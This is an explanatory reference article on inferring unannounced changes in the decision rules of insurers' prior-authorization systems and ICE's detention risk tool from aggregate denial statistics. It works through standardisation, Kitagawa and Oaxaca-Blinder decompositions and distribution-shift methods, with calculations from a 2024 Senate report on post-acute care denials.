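# Detecting silent policy shifts in automated decision systems from aggregate outcome statistics

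## Decision rules, case mix and outcome rates

An automated decision system is software that approves, denies, scores or sorts cases about people, together with any staff who act on its output. Health insurers use such systems when deciding which treatments to pay for, and US immigration authorities use one when deciding whom to detain. The organisation running a system can change how it treats cases without telling outsiders, who often see only aggregate outcome statistics, such as the yearly numbers of requests and denials. These statistics change when the organisation treats cases differently, but also when the cases themselves change, for example when more patients are very ill or fewer detainees have criminal records. Separating these two causes is a statistical problem, and simple arithmetic is enough to illustrate most of the difficulty.

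Official definitions of automated decision systems include tools that only assist a human decision-maker. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it produces a score or summary that an officer reads before deciding, but not if it only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. Colorado's legislature used similar wording in a 2026 statute, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler quotes as covering output that serves to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused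 on Transparency* (2026), unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it.

The decision rule is how the whole system turns a case into an outcome, whether software or a person makes the decision. *The Case for Temporal Transparency* (Ferreira, Zafar and Gummadi, 2016) treats it as an unknown function from inputs to outputs, a description that fits both Facebook's news feed and New York police stops. A silent policy shift is a change in the decision rule that nobody announces to the people affected or to the regulator. The shift may be harsh or lenient, deliberate or accidental, and it may even correct an earlier error.

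### Prior authorization and post-acute care

Much of the evidence on such shifts comes from prior authorization in American health insurance, which requires a patient or doctor to get the insurer's approval before care begins. When a doctor orders a scan or a few weeks of rehabilitation, care is on hold until the insurer has reviewed the request, according to AcademyHealth's *A Decisionmakers Guide to Competing Health Evidence* (2026). Traditional Medicare, the federal programme for Americans aged 65 and over, mostly reviews claims after the care. Medicare Advantage, the alternative that private insurers run under contract with the government, often requires approval first.

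The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports that insurers fully or partly denied about 3.4 million of more than 46 million Medicare Advantage requests in 2022, or 7.4%. That figure counts initial denials, including any that insurers or outside reviewers later reversed. A final denial rate would exclude those reversals and could be lower, so a denial rate (denials divided by decided requests) is hard to interpret unless its publisher states which kind of denial it counts.

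Post-acute care is care after a hospital stay. Its providers include skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy; inpatient rehabilitation facilities, for patients who need intense therapy; and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat chronically and critically ill people over longer periods. In 2022, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied requests for post-acute care far more often than requests overall. The post-acute denial rate was about three times the overall rate at UnitedHealthcare and CVS, and more than 16 times the overall rate at Humana.

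### How a decision rule changes

The best-documented changes to a decision rule are those US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made to its Risk Classification Assessment, which it has used since 2012 to recommend detention or release. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the tool's scoring rules through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. They found that ICE had changed the points assigned to certain criminal offences and moved the thresholds between risk levels. Characteristics that once counted as a low risk of danger later counted as moderate. Two people with the same history could therefore receive different recommendations in different years.

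ICE also removed two of the tool's four original recommendations, which were detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, and referral to a supervisor. The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE removed the bond option in 2015, which came to light through data the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained under the same freedom-of-information law. ICE removed the release option after the change of administration in 2017, and the public learned of it from a 2018 Reuters report.

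A company can tighten a decision rule even when its software cannot deny requests. EviCore, which reviews prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, uses an algorithm that either approves a request or passes it to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can deny it. The algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval, and requests below a set threshold go to human review. Raising that threshold from 75% to 95%, for example, would expose more requests to possible denial. Former employees told ProPublica in 2024 that EviCore adjusts this threshold, which some insiders call "the dial". They said the company sometimes did so without its clients' knowledge and reversed the change when doctors or employers complained. Cigna, which owns EviCore, responded that the algorithms serve only to speed up the approval of appropriate care. Even if that is true, EviCore could still raise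 the threshold so that the algorithm approves fewer requests.

Other shifts come with a new model, a new contractor or new instructions to staff. The Senate investigators found all of these among Medicare Advantage insurers, including training sessions at Humana that came before a rise in denials for long-term acute care hospitals. Retraining a model on newer data is more routine, and under the Canadian guide it needs no new impact assessment when it does not significantly affect how the system functions. A series of small retrainings could in principle change a decision rule substantially without triggering an assessment.

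### Software and staff in a single number

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work of such a system into steps. Software turns the features of a case into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a category, such as "high risk". A staff member sees the category and makes the decision. Through the organisation's policy, managers choose which cases get a score, who sees it and what actions staff may take in response. A change at any of these points can alter the outcome, but outcome statistics record only the end result.

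Suppose that software approves 80% of requests and sends the other 20% to reviewers, who deny half of what they see. The denial rate is 10%. A year later it is 15%. The company may have changed the software's threshold so that 30% of requests go to reviewers, who still deny half. Or it may have left the software alone and told the reviewers to be stricter, so that they now deny 75% of the 20% they see. Either change would produce a 15% denial rate, so no one can tell which happened from the numbers of requests and denials alone.

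After ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment tool, actual releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, according to Hausman (2025), *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. The remaining releases were all decided by people. Officers still sometimes ordered release against the tool's recommendation, though supervisors overruled them more often than before. ICE had removed one of the tool's possible recommendations, but an analyst who inferred the tool's behavior from the release rate would have concluded that ICE had made it stricter. Hausman could separate the tool's recommendations from the final decisions because the records included both.

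Research on AI systems has the same limit. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) presents tests that detect a change in the behaviour of groups of AI agents from their outputs alone, but the source of the change can be narrowed down only where some components stay fixed. In the Medicare Advantage inquiry, the Senate staff called their data troubling regardless of whether predictive technology or human discretion caused the denials. That position is reasonable for a regulator because the patient goes without the care either way, and it is the reason for counting staff as part of the system.

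### Totals, tables and single requests

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on how finely the available records divide the cases. The coarsest records contain only the total numbers of requests and denials. The Senate staff complained that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which oversees Medicare Advantage, collected figures without a breakdown by type of care, so it was unclear whether insurers were singling out particular services.

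Tables by stratum are more informative. They list the number of requests and denials for each stratum, a group of cases that share recorded features such as facility type or risk level. The Senate subcommittee could compare post-acute care with everything else because it demanded such figures from the three insurers.

Request-level data have one row per request, with its features and its outcome. Evans and Koulish obtained such data for thousands of ICE cases. With these records, an analyst can form strata that suit the question instead of accepting someone else's categories. But the records include only the cases that somebody wrote down. New York's police recorded every pedestrian they stopped but none of those they watched and let pass, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that nobody can reconstruct the full rule for stopping people from such a file.

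### The overall rate as a weighted sum

The case mix is the make-up of the cases that reach the system in a period. One identity ties it to the decision rule:

overall denial rate = sum over all strata of (share of cases in the stratum × denial rate in the stratum)

The overall denial rate is D = Σ wₖdₖ, where wₖ is the share of cases in stratum k, dₖ is the denial rate in that stratum, and the shares add up to 1. The identity holds exactly however the cases are divided, because it only groups the same denials. The shares describe the case mix. The rates within strata reflect the decision rule, provided that the cases in each stratum stay similar from one period to the next.

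Suppose a system handles two strata of requests, routine ones in A and costly ones in B. It denies 5% of A and 50% of B. If B makes up 10% of cases, the overall denial rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. The table compares this scenario with two others.

| Situation | Share of cases in B | Denial rate in A | Denial rate in B | Overall denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few costly requests | 10% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
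| More costly requests, same rule | 20% | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| Few costly requests, stricter rule | 10% | 5% | 95% | 14% |

Suppose first that B grows from 10% to 20% of cases. The overall denial rate rises by almost half, from 9.5% to 14%, although the system treats each request as it would have before. Now suppose that B shrinks back to 10% of cases while the system begins to deny 95% of them. The overall rate stays at 14%, but the chance of approval for a patient with a costly request falls from 50% to 5%. The overall rate alone therefore cannot show whether the policy has shifted.

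The second case requires the two changes to offset each other exactly, but a partial offset is quite likely, because a stricter rule can itself reduce the number of requests it would deny. At a 2019 meeting with Vermont's Medicaid programme, EviCore presented figures in which requests for radiology imaging had fallen by 16% and cardiology requests by 38% in little more than a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect", meaning that doctors who know someone is checking send fewer inappropriate requests. Doctors told ProPublica that the burden of fighting the company deters legitimate requests too. On either account, the requests doctors stop sending are those most likely to be denied, so the denial rate understates how strict the rule has become.

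CVS also provides a real example of the first case. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests it subjected to prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while its enrolment grew by roughly 40% and its denial rate for those requests stayed relatively stable. An insurer can thus change its own case mix by requiring approval for a wider range of care. More patients then receive refusals even though the denial rate for each type of request stays the same, and the change is visible only in the counts.

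The overall rate can also hide a large change in a small stratum. If a type of care makes up 2% of requests and its denial rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a good average can mask medical software's worsening performance for some groups of patients.

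Case mix also distorts comparisons between organisations. ProPublica compared EviCore's denial rate in Arkansas, almost 20% since 2021, with a rate of about 7% for Medicare Advantage. But insurers hire EviCore for the most specialised and expensive procedures, so some of that gap could exist even if both applied the same rule. With tables by stratum, an analyst can hold each stratum's share of cases fixed and recompute the overall rate, which statisticians call standardisation. This does not remove the problem entirely, because cases within a stratum may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

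### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers call the two kinds of change covariate shift and concept shift. Here X stands for the features of a case, Y for the outcome, and A and B for two periods. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), which takes its terms from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, defines covariate shift as P_A(X) ≠ P_B(X) with P_A(Y|X) = P_B(Y|X), meaning that the inputs change but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not. In concept shift, that chance changes for some kinds of case, so P_A(Y|X) ≠ P_B(Y|X). Growth in the costly stratum under a constant rule is purely covariate shift. The move from 50% to 95% denials is concept shift, concealed by an accompanying covariate shift.

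Researchers usually have a different Y in mind. In the medical setting of Dolin and colleagues, Y is the truth that a model tries to predict, such as whether a patient has a disease, and concept shift means that the world has changed while the model has stayed the same. For someone monitoring an insurer, Y is the insurer's decision, and concept shift means that the insurer has changed how it decides. Dolin and colleagues, who call concept shift "concept drift", also define it as a change in the link between the inputs and Y while the inputs stay the same. In real case files the inputs usually change too, so a method for finding policy shifts has to work when both change together.

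Some cases cannot be compared across periods. If a new therapy comes on the market and doctors begin to request it, the earlier period contains no decisions about it, so the data cannot show whether the insurer has become stricter towards it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove more generally that when one period contains kinds of case that the other lacks, the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values. Their remedy uses a technique called entropic optimal transport to pair cases in one period with similar cases in the other, then averages the difference in outcomes over the pairs. This gives a definite number, but a regulator who uses it relies on a judgement about which old cases resemble the new therapy closely enough, and an insurer accused of tightening its rule would presumably contest that judgement first.

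## Adjusting outcome rates for case mix

Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. A town with many old residents can have more deaths per head than a town of young families, even if its residents are healthier at every age. In January 1844, the actuary Neison told the Statistical Society of London that no two districts had the same distribution of ages, and described two ways to correct for this. They are now called direct and indirect standardisation (Keiding and Clayton, 2014, *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*). Both also work for denial rates, with requests in place of people, denials in place of deaths, and strata such as facility types in place of age groups.

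### Direct and indirect standardisation

Let w₀ and d₀ be a stratum's share of requests and its denial rate in the earlier period, and w₁ and d₁ the same quantities in the later period. All sums run over the strata. Direct standardisation applies the later denial rates to the earlier case mix:

directly standardised rate = Σ w₀d₁

The analyst compares the standardised rate with the actual earlier rate, Σ w₀d₀. Both use the same mix, so any difference comes from the rates within strata. In the earlier example of routine and costly requests, if only the costly requests grow in number, the standardised rate stays at 9.5%, while the stricter rule raises it to 14%.

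Indirect standardisation applies the earlier rates to the later cases. With n₁ for the number of later requests in a stratum:

observed / expected = total later denials / Σ n₁d₀

The ratio is the number of denials the system issued divided by the number the old rule would have produced on the same requests. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive under a stricter rule, 900 routine and 100 costly, and the system denies 140. At the old denial rates of 5% for routine requests and 50% for costly ones, the old rule would have produced 45 + 50 = 95 denials, so the ratio is 140/95, or 1.47. If the rule stays the same but the mix changes to 800 routine and 200 costly requests, the system again issues 140 denials, but the old rates would also give 40 + 100 = 140, so the ratio is 1.

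The indirect method needs less data because its numerator is a single total, so an outsider can use it without knowing how the later denials divide among the strata. Keiding and Clayton give an example from 1905, when British statisticians wanted to study the falling birth rate but English records did not include mothers' ages. The statisticians used Sweden's 1891 birth rates by age to calculate how many births to expect.

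However, the ratios are hard to compare with each other because each one weights the strata by its own later cases. Two insurers with identical denial rates in every stratum can have different ratios if one receives a larger share of costly requests. The statistician Yule pointed out faults of this kind in 1934. They matter little when comparing two periods for a single insurer.

Both methods assume that, under a given rule, requests in the same stratum would have the same average chance of denial whichever period they arrived in. Keiding and Clayton call the general form of this assumption conditional exchangeability. The assumption fails if the patients who ask for skilled nursing become healthier from one year to the next, and the change in patients then looks like a change in the rule.

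### Kitagawa's decomposition

Direct standardisation uses the old mix and indirect standardisation the new one, so they can give slightly different estimates of the same change. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that averages the two. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out for two groups. For two periods, with D₀ and D₁ as the overall denial rates, it reads:

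D₁ − D₀ = Σ ½(w₀ + w₁)(d₁ − d₀) + Σ ½(d₀ + d₁)(w₁ − w₀)

The first sum is the part of the change due to rates within strata, and the second is the part due to the mix. The two sums always add up to the whole change.

The formula can detect a shift that doesn't change the overall denial rate. For example, costly requests might fall from 20% to 10% of cases while the system goes from denying 50% of them to denying 95%. Their denial rate has risen by 45 points and their average share is 15%, so the within-strata part is 0.15 × 45 = +6.75 points. The mix part is −6.75 points because costly requests have become rarer.

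Kitagawa also offered a version with a third term, for the part of the change due to shares and rates changing together. The two-part version divides this term equally between the other two, which is simple but arbitrary. Both versions need only shares and rates, so Oaxaca and Sierminska note that an organisation can publish enough for the calculation without revealing individual records.

### Post-acute denials from 2019 to 2022

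The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the necessary figures for post-acute care from three Medicare Advantage insurers and printed them in an appendix to its October 2024 report. The report describes UnitedHealthcare's figures as initial denials.

| Insurer and facility type | Requests, 2019 | Denial rate, 2019 | Requests, 2022 | Denial rate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
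| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 215,469 | 1.4% | 272,687 | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 34,476 | 43.6% | 46,395 | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 7,802 | 53.7% | 8,393 | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 80,300 | 7.1% | 65,897 | 6.3% |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 24,129 | 55.4% | 32,752 | 51.3% |
| Humana, long-term acute care | 7,067 | 57.3% | 8,882 | 61.4% |
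| CVS, skilled nursing | 116,941 | 18.8% | 189,762 | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 27,441 | 39.3% | 39,468 | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 5,335 | 61.7% | 6,618 | 72.5% |

The standardised rates and decompositions below are this reference's own calculations from these figures. The first step is to convert the rates to counts. UnitedHealthcare's 2019 rates imply about 3,017 denials for skilled nursing, 15,032 for inpatient rehabilitation and 4,190 for long-term acute care, for a total of 22,238 denials out of 257,747 requests, or 8.6%. The same calculation for 2022 gives 74,510 out of 327,475, or 22.8%. The subcommittee's pooled figures are 8.7% and 22.7%, and the small differences are consistent with rounding in the table.

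The second step is to apply Kitagawa's formula to each facility type. The results are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Facility type | Average share × change in rate | Average rate × change in share |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 83.4% × 11.2 = +9.34 | 7.0% × −0.33 = −0.02 |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 13.8% × 27.8 = +3.83 | 57.5% × 0.79 = +0.46 |
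| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 2.8% × 30.0 = +0.84 | 68.7% × −0.46 = −0.32 |
| UnitedHealthcare, total | +14.0 | +0.1 |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 66.7% × −0.8 = −0.53 | 6.7% × −10.74 = −0.72 |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 26.0% × −4.1 = −1.07 | 53.4% × 8.82 = +4.70 |
| Humana, long-term acute care | 7.3% × 4.1 = +0.30 | 59.4% × 1.92 = +1.14 |
| Humana, total | −1.3 | +5.1 |

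UnitedHealthcare's pooled denial rate rose by 14.1 points between 2019 and 2022. About 14.0 of those points came from changes in denial rates within facility types, and almost none from a shift towards facilities with high denial rates. At its 2019 rates for each facility type, the company would have denied about 28,600 of the 2022 requests. It denied about 74,500, or 2.6 times as many.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so that rate alone would not have revealed the rise in post-acute denials. If post-acute care had been a constant 2% of all requests, a 14.1-point rise in its denial rate would have added only 0.3 points to the overall rate. The mix of requests also changed. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many home health care requests as in 2021, partly because it had begun to require authorization for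 home services that had not needed it. If it approved most of those requests, they lowered the overall rate while denials for facilities rose.

For Humana, by contrast, the within-type part of the change was −1.3 points, and the denial rate fell in two of the three facility types. The pooled rate still rose by 3.8 points, from 20.7% to 24.6%, which on its own would suggest a moderate tightening. The change in mix contributed +5.1 points, because requests for skilled nursing, which Humana rarely denies, fell by 18% while requests for inpatient rehabilitation grew by 36%. Rounding in the published rates could move the within-type figure by at most 0.1 points, too little to change its sign.

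Humana's rule eased between 2019 and 2020 and then tightened. The pooled rate barely moved in the first year, from 20.7% to 20.2%, because a within-type change of −6.6 points was almost cancelled out by a mix change of +6.0. From 2020 to 2022 the within-type part was +5.7 points and the mix part −1.4. The rule in 2022 was therefore slightly easier than in 2019 but clearly tighter than in 2020. Humana had relaxed some of its requirements early in the pandemic, so 2020 is a poor baseline for normal practice but a good one for finding when patients began to face more refusals.

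Some of the +5.1 points attributed to mix may also come from Humana's own decisions about what to review. Its skilled nursing requests fell by 38% in 2020 alone. The subcommittee notes that insurers' pandemic measures included suspending prior authorization at post-acute facilities in some parts of the country. An admission that needs no authorization produces no request, so it does not appear in the table.

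CVS's post-acute denial rate, which the subcommittee called relatively stable, rose from 24.1% to 25.9%. Denial rates rose in all three facility types, which added 2.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The change in case mix subtracted 0.8 points because requests for skilled nursing, which has the lowest denial rate, grew fastest.

| | UnitedHealthcare | Humana | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate, 2019 | 8.6% | 20.7% | 24.1% |
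| Pooled rate, 2022 | 22.8% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| 2022 rates applied to the 2019 mix | 22.6% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| 2019 rates applied to the 2022 mix | 8.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% |
| Observed / expected denials, 2022 | 2.61 | 0.95 | 1.11 |

A single baseline can mislead, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with others. The R package DecisionDrift (causalfragility-lab, 2026) includes such a check, which drops one period at a time and shows whether the apparent drift in decisions remains.

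### Many features at once

Three facility types fit in a small table. Request-level data may also include the patient's age, diagnosis, hospital and earlier treatment, and crossing all of these produces thousands of strata, most with few cases or none. The usual answer is to replace the table of old denial rates with a model of the old rule:

1. Fit a model to the old cases that predicts, from the features of a request, whether the insurer denied it.
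2. Apply the model to every new case and add up the predicted chances of denial.
3. Compare this expected number with the denials the insurer actually issued.

This is indirect standardisation with a model in place of the strata. The model predicts the insurer's decision, so a good prediction matches that decision, whether or not it was medically right. Some old cases are worth setting aside before fitting, to test the model. If its expected total is off by two points on those cases, a two-point gap on the new cases is not evidence of a policy shift.

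Economists reached a similar method from another direction. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of each other's work or of Kitagawa's, each published a way to split a wage gap between two groups. For two periods of denials, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can take this form:

D₁ − D₀ = (x̄₁ − x̄₀)β₀ + x̄₁(β₁ − β₀)

Here x̄₀ and x̄₁ are the average features of the cases in each period. The coefficients β₀ and β₁ come from a separate linear regression for each period and measure how much each feature adds to the chance of denial. The first term is the "explained" part, due to different cases, and the second is the "unexplained" part, due to different treatment of the same features. Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that this method and Kitagawa's give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, every feature is categorical, the regression is ordinary least squares, and both methods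 use the same reference rates. In that sense, Kitagawa's formula is a special case of this method.

The method can also compare groups of things other than people. *An Application of the Oaxaca-Blinder Decomposition to the Price Deflation Problem* (Aizcorbe and de Haan, 2024) uses it to split changes in average prices into inflation and quality. An average price can rise because shops charge more for the same goods or because customers buy better ones, so a rise is ambiguous in the same way as a rise in a denial rate.

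A straight-line regression can predict a chance of denial below 0% or above 100%. *Black Lives Matter*, a study of racial gaps in oral cancer screening, avoids this problem by using a version for non-linear models, which applies one group's fitted model to the other group's cases and averages the predictions. If the groups are the old and new periods, applying the old period's model to the new period's cases gives the three-step procedure above.

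*Decomposing mental health inequities*, a British study of ethnic and gender gaps, points out that the unexplained part also includes the contribution of unobserved factors. If an insurer's patients became less ill in ways the data do not show, the insurer would have an unexplained rise in denials even if its rule had not changed.

Reweighting allows the same comparison without a model of the decisions. The analyst weights each old case by its type's share of the new cases divided by that type's share of the old cases. For Humana between 2019 and 2022, the weights are 0.85 for skilled nursing, 1.41 for inpatient rehabilitation and 1.30 for long-term acute care. The weighted 2019 denial rate is 26.0%, compared with an actual 2022 rate of 24.6%. With many features, the analyst can train a classifier to predict which period a case came from and derive the weights from its predicted probabilities.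 The analyst can set the weights before looking at any denials, which leaves less room to adjust the method until it gives a convenient answer.

### Attributing a change to the cases or to the rule

Most recent work in machine learning addresses the related question of why a model has become less accurate. The same mathematics applies if we replace the model's error with the insurer's denial.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the observation that two periods are comparable only on the kinds of case that both contain. They define a shared population that gives most weight to cases common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of a kind of case x in the old and new periods, its frequency in the shared population is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). With R₀(x) and R₁(x) for the chance of denial under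 the old and new rules, the change splits into three terms:

- the average of R₀ over the shared cases minus its average over the old cases, which is due to the cases
- the average of R₁ − R₀ over the shared cases, which is due to the rule
- the average of R₁ over the new cases minus its average over the shared cases, which is again due to the cases

To estimate these, they train a classifier to tell the periods apart. With equal numbers of cases from both periods, each old case is weighted by its predicted probability of being new, and each new case by its predicted probability of being old. A case that could only come from one period gets a weight near zero. For Humana's three facility types, the middle term comes to −1.3 points, the same as with Kitagawa's formula. The method matters more when there are many features and the periods overlap little. Ordinary reweighting can then give a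 few unusual cases very large weights, while these weights never exceed 1.

In one of their experiments, they trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, deliberately leaving out education. When they used it in Maryland, where education levels differ, its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between features and employment. This was correct given the features it had, but adding education brought accuracy in Maryland up to 70%. Someone monitoring an insurer could likewise mistake a missing feature for a change of rule.

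*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that uses the same split between cases and outcomes but tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has suffered a change above a chosen tolerance. This suits a policy shift aimed at one kind of patient, which an average over all cases would dilute. SHIFT still needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a changed relationship in one subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests. If a regulator used such a test on a small insurer and found no change, that would be little evidence that the insurer's policy had stayed the same.

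If SHIFT finds an affected subgroup, it looks for the features responsible and lists every candidate explanation that the data don't rule out. A small sample rules out few explanations, so a long list may only reflect the sample size.

Credit-risk teams face a similar problem and must act on what they find. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed sequence of steps for when a credit score gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The team first checks whether the drop exceeds a set threshold by more than chance could explain. It then removes the effect of new and discontinued products, adjusts for the mix of the remaining products, and adjusts for borrowers' other features. Only the drop that remains counts as a sign that the model itself has deteriorated. Wang tested the procedure in simulations.

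Following the steps in a fixed order makes the result harder to manipulate, but a regulator examining denial rates should not copy the first step. It should adjust for case mix before deciding whether anything has changed. With any threshold above 0.6 points, an investigation of Humana's pooled rate in 2020 would have stopped at the first step, although rates within facility types had fallen by 6.6 points.

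More ambitious methods try to identify the exact mechanism that changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in performance among candidate mechanisms listed by the analyst. In one of its examples, a simple model's error changes by the same amount in two scenarios, so the analyst has to specify how the mechanisms can shift before attributing the change to them. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider who does not know how an insurer's system is built. The two-way split between cases and rule requires much less knowledge of the system.

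### Strata that are too coarse

Adjusting with strata that are too coarse can reverse a conclusion. In 1882 the Danish statistician Westergaard compared 341 deaths among doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected from the death rates of men of the same age. National rates gave an expected 301 deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. Separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts gave 392, which made doctors look healthier than their neighbours. Many doctors lived in Copenhagen, where death rates were high, and the expected deaths among them rose from 98 with national rates to 156 with local ones.

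Humana's figures show the same pattern. Its 2022 denial rate is 1.18 times the 2019 rate without stratification, but stratifying by three facility types gives a ratio of observed to expected denials of 0.95. For UnitedHealthcare, the same adjustment lowers the ratio only from 2.64 to 2.61.

Westergaard advised dividing the cases until dividing them further no longer changes the result. By that standard UnitedHealthcare's result looks steadier than Humana's, but it has passed only one such test. Skilled nursing requests include people recovering from strokes, falls and surgery, and the table does not separate them. The government also responded to the pandemic by waiving, from March 2020, the rule that a patient must spend three days in hospital before Medicare covers skilled nursing. Medicare Advantage insurers did not have to follow all of these rules, but the waiver may still have changed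 who asked for a place. Finer strata would help if the insurers released them, up to the point where each contains too few cases for a stable rate.

### Cases without a counterpart

Standardisation also requires an old denial rate for every stratum of new cases, and there is none for the home health services that UnitedHealthcare newly brought under prior authorization.

A regression fitted to the old cases hides this gap because it still gives a predicted chance of denial for a new kind of request, extrapolated from other services. The methods of Cai and colleagues and of Wang keep such cases separate, so the gap stays visible. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under performed poorly on the general population, and their method correctly assigned most of the drop in performance to the term for unfamiliar cases.

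Restricting the comparison to the shared population means that the estimate of the policy shift covers only familiar cases. An insurer that decides requests for old services as before but denies most requests for new ones would show no shift in this estimate. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should therefore also publish the number of excluded cases and their denial rate.

### Features that the system assigns

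The worst mistake is to adjust for something the system itself produces, such as the risk levels that ICE's tool assigns. Suppose that officers detain 40% of 500 low-risk people and 80% of 500 moderate-risk people, for an overall rate of 60%. The agency then lowers a threshold so that 200 of the low-risk people become moderate. Officers still detain 40% of low-risk people (120 of 300) and 80% of moderate-risk people (560 of 700), so the overall rate rises to 68%, but the rate adjusted to the original mix of risk levels stays at 60%.

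Kitagawa's formula, with risk levels as strata, attributes all 8 points to the mix of levels and none to the rates within them. The analyst would wrongly report that the agency is dealing with more dangerous people, when the people are the same and the agency has changed its rule. Adjusting for the criminal records behind the risk levels would have revealed the change, because detention would have become more likely for people with the same record.

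*When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) examines what happens when analysts adjust for an AI-generated summary instead of the underlying record. It divides the resulting error into three terms. The first arises when cases with the same label differ in ways that affect both the outcome and the group they belong to. The second arises when a label covers different underlying cases in the study population and the target population. The third arises when the analyst standardises to the wrong mix of labels. The second is the most relevant to a moved threshold, because moving the threshold changes who is labelled "moderate risk", which can change a standardised rate even if the first kind of error is absent.

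The obvious remedy is to use only features from before the system handles a case, but even these depend on software. Singh and colleagues compared the performance of a hospital readmission model at two hospitals and found that its accuracy was 6.1% lower at the second. The number of emergency visits was a possible cause of both the difference in patients and the difference in outcomes, but the hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the difference in patients no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. When a feature seems to explain both kinds of difference, there is good reason to check whether its definition has changed.

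*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such checks systematic with a map of everything that feeds a system, from outside events through data processing to the final decision. The operator traces a change back through the map to its source. The scheme includes a category for changes whose cause nobody can determine, because a hidden fault and an unrecorded outside event would look the same. The method is still a proposal, illustrated with an invented example, and it requires access that only the operator has.

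Insurers may also influence facility type, the basis of the calculations above. Notes on a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages post-acute care, describe coordinators using its algorithm to find the "optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. Under some payment arrangements, they were also to "influence" the placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not make authorization decisions about admissions. If coordinators steered patients towards home care when the company would have refused their facility requests, those patients never became denials, and the rise of 14.0 points within facility types understates the change. The table shows no sign of large-scale steering, since skilled nursing requests grew by 27% and kept their share of the total, but it has no column for home care, where those patients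 would have gone.

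## How much could unrecorded differences between cases explain?

The decomposition attributed almost all of UnitedHealthcare's rise in post-acute denials to changes within facility types, but it treated all requests for the same facility type as alike. The figures do not record how ill the patients were, what their doctors wrote, or whether anyone at home could look after them. If requests became weaker between 2019 and 2022, an unchanged rule would have produced more denials. No adjustment can remove an unrecorded difference, but the size it would need to be to explain the figures can be estimated with simple arithmetic, and for some of UnitedHealthcare's figures that size is implausibly large.

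### Ranges instead of single estimates

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the basic case, in which some outcomes are missing. Let p be the share of cases with known outcomes and r the denial rate among them. The denial rate among the other cases could be anything from 0 to 1, so:

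p × r ≤ overall denial rate ≤ p × r + (1 − p)

The width of the range is 1 − p, the share of missing outcomes. Unlike sampling error, this width does not shrink as the sample grows, because the new cases have missing outcomes too.

For a silent policy shift, the missing outcomes are the decisions the old rule would have made on the new cases. Standardisation fills them in by assuming the old rule would have denied the same share of each stratum as before. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, call this kind of assumption time invariance. It holds if nothing that affects the outcome has changed except the policy. A weaker assumption, bounded variation, is that the old rule's denial rate would have changed by no more than a stated amount.

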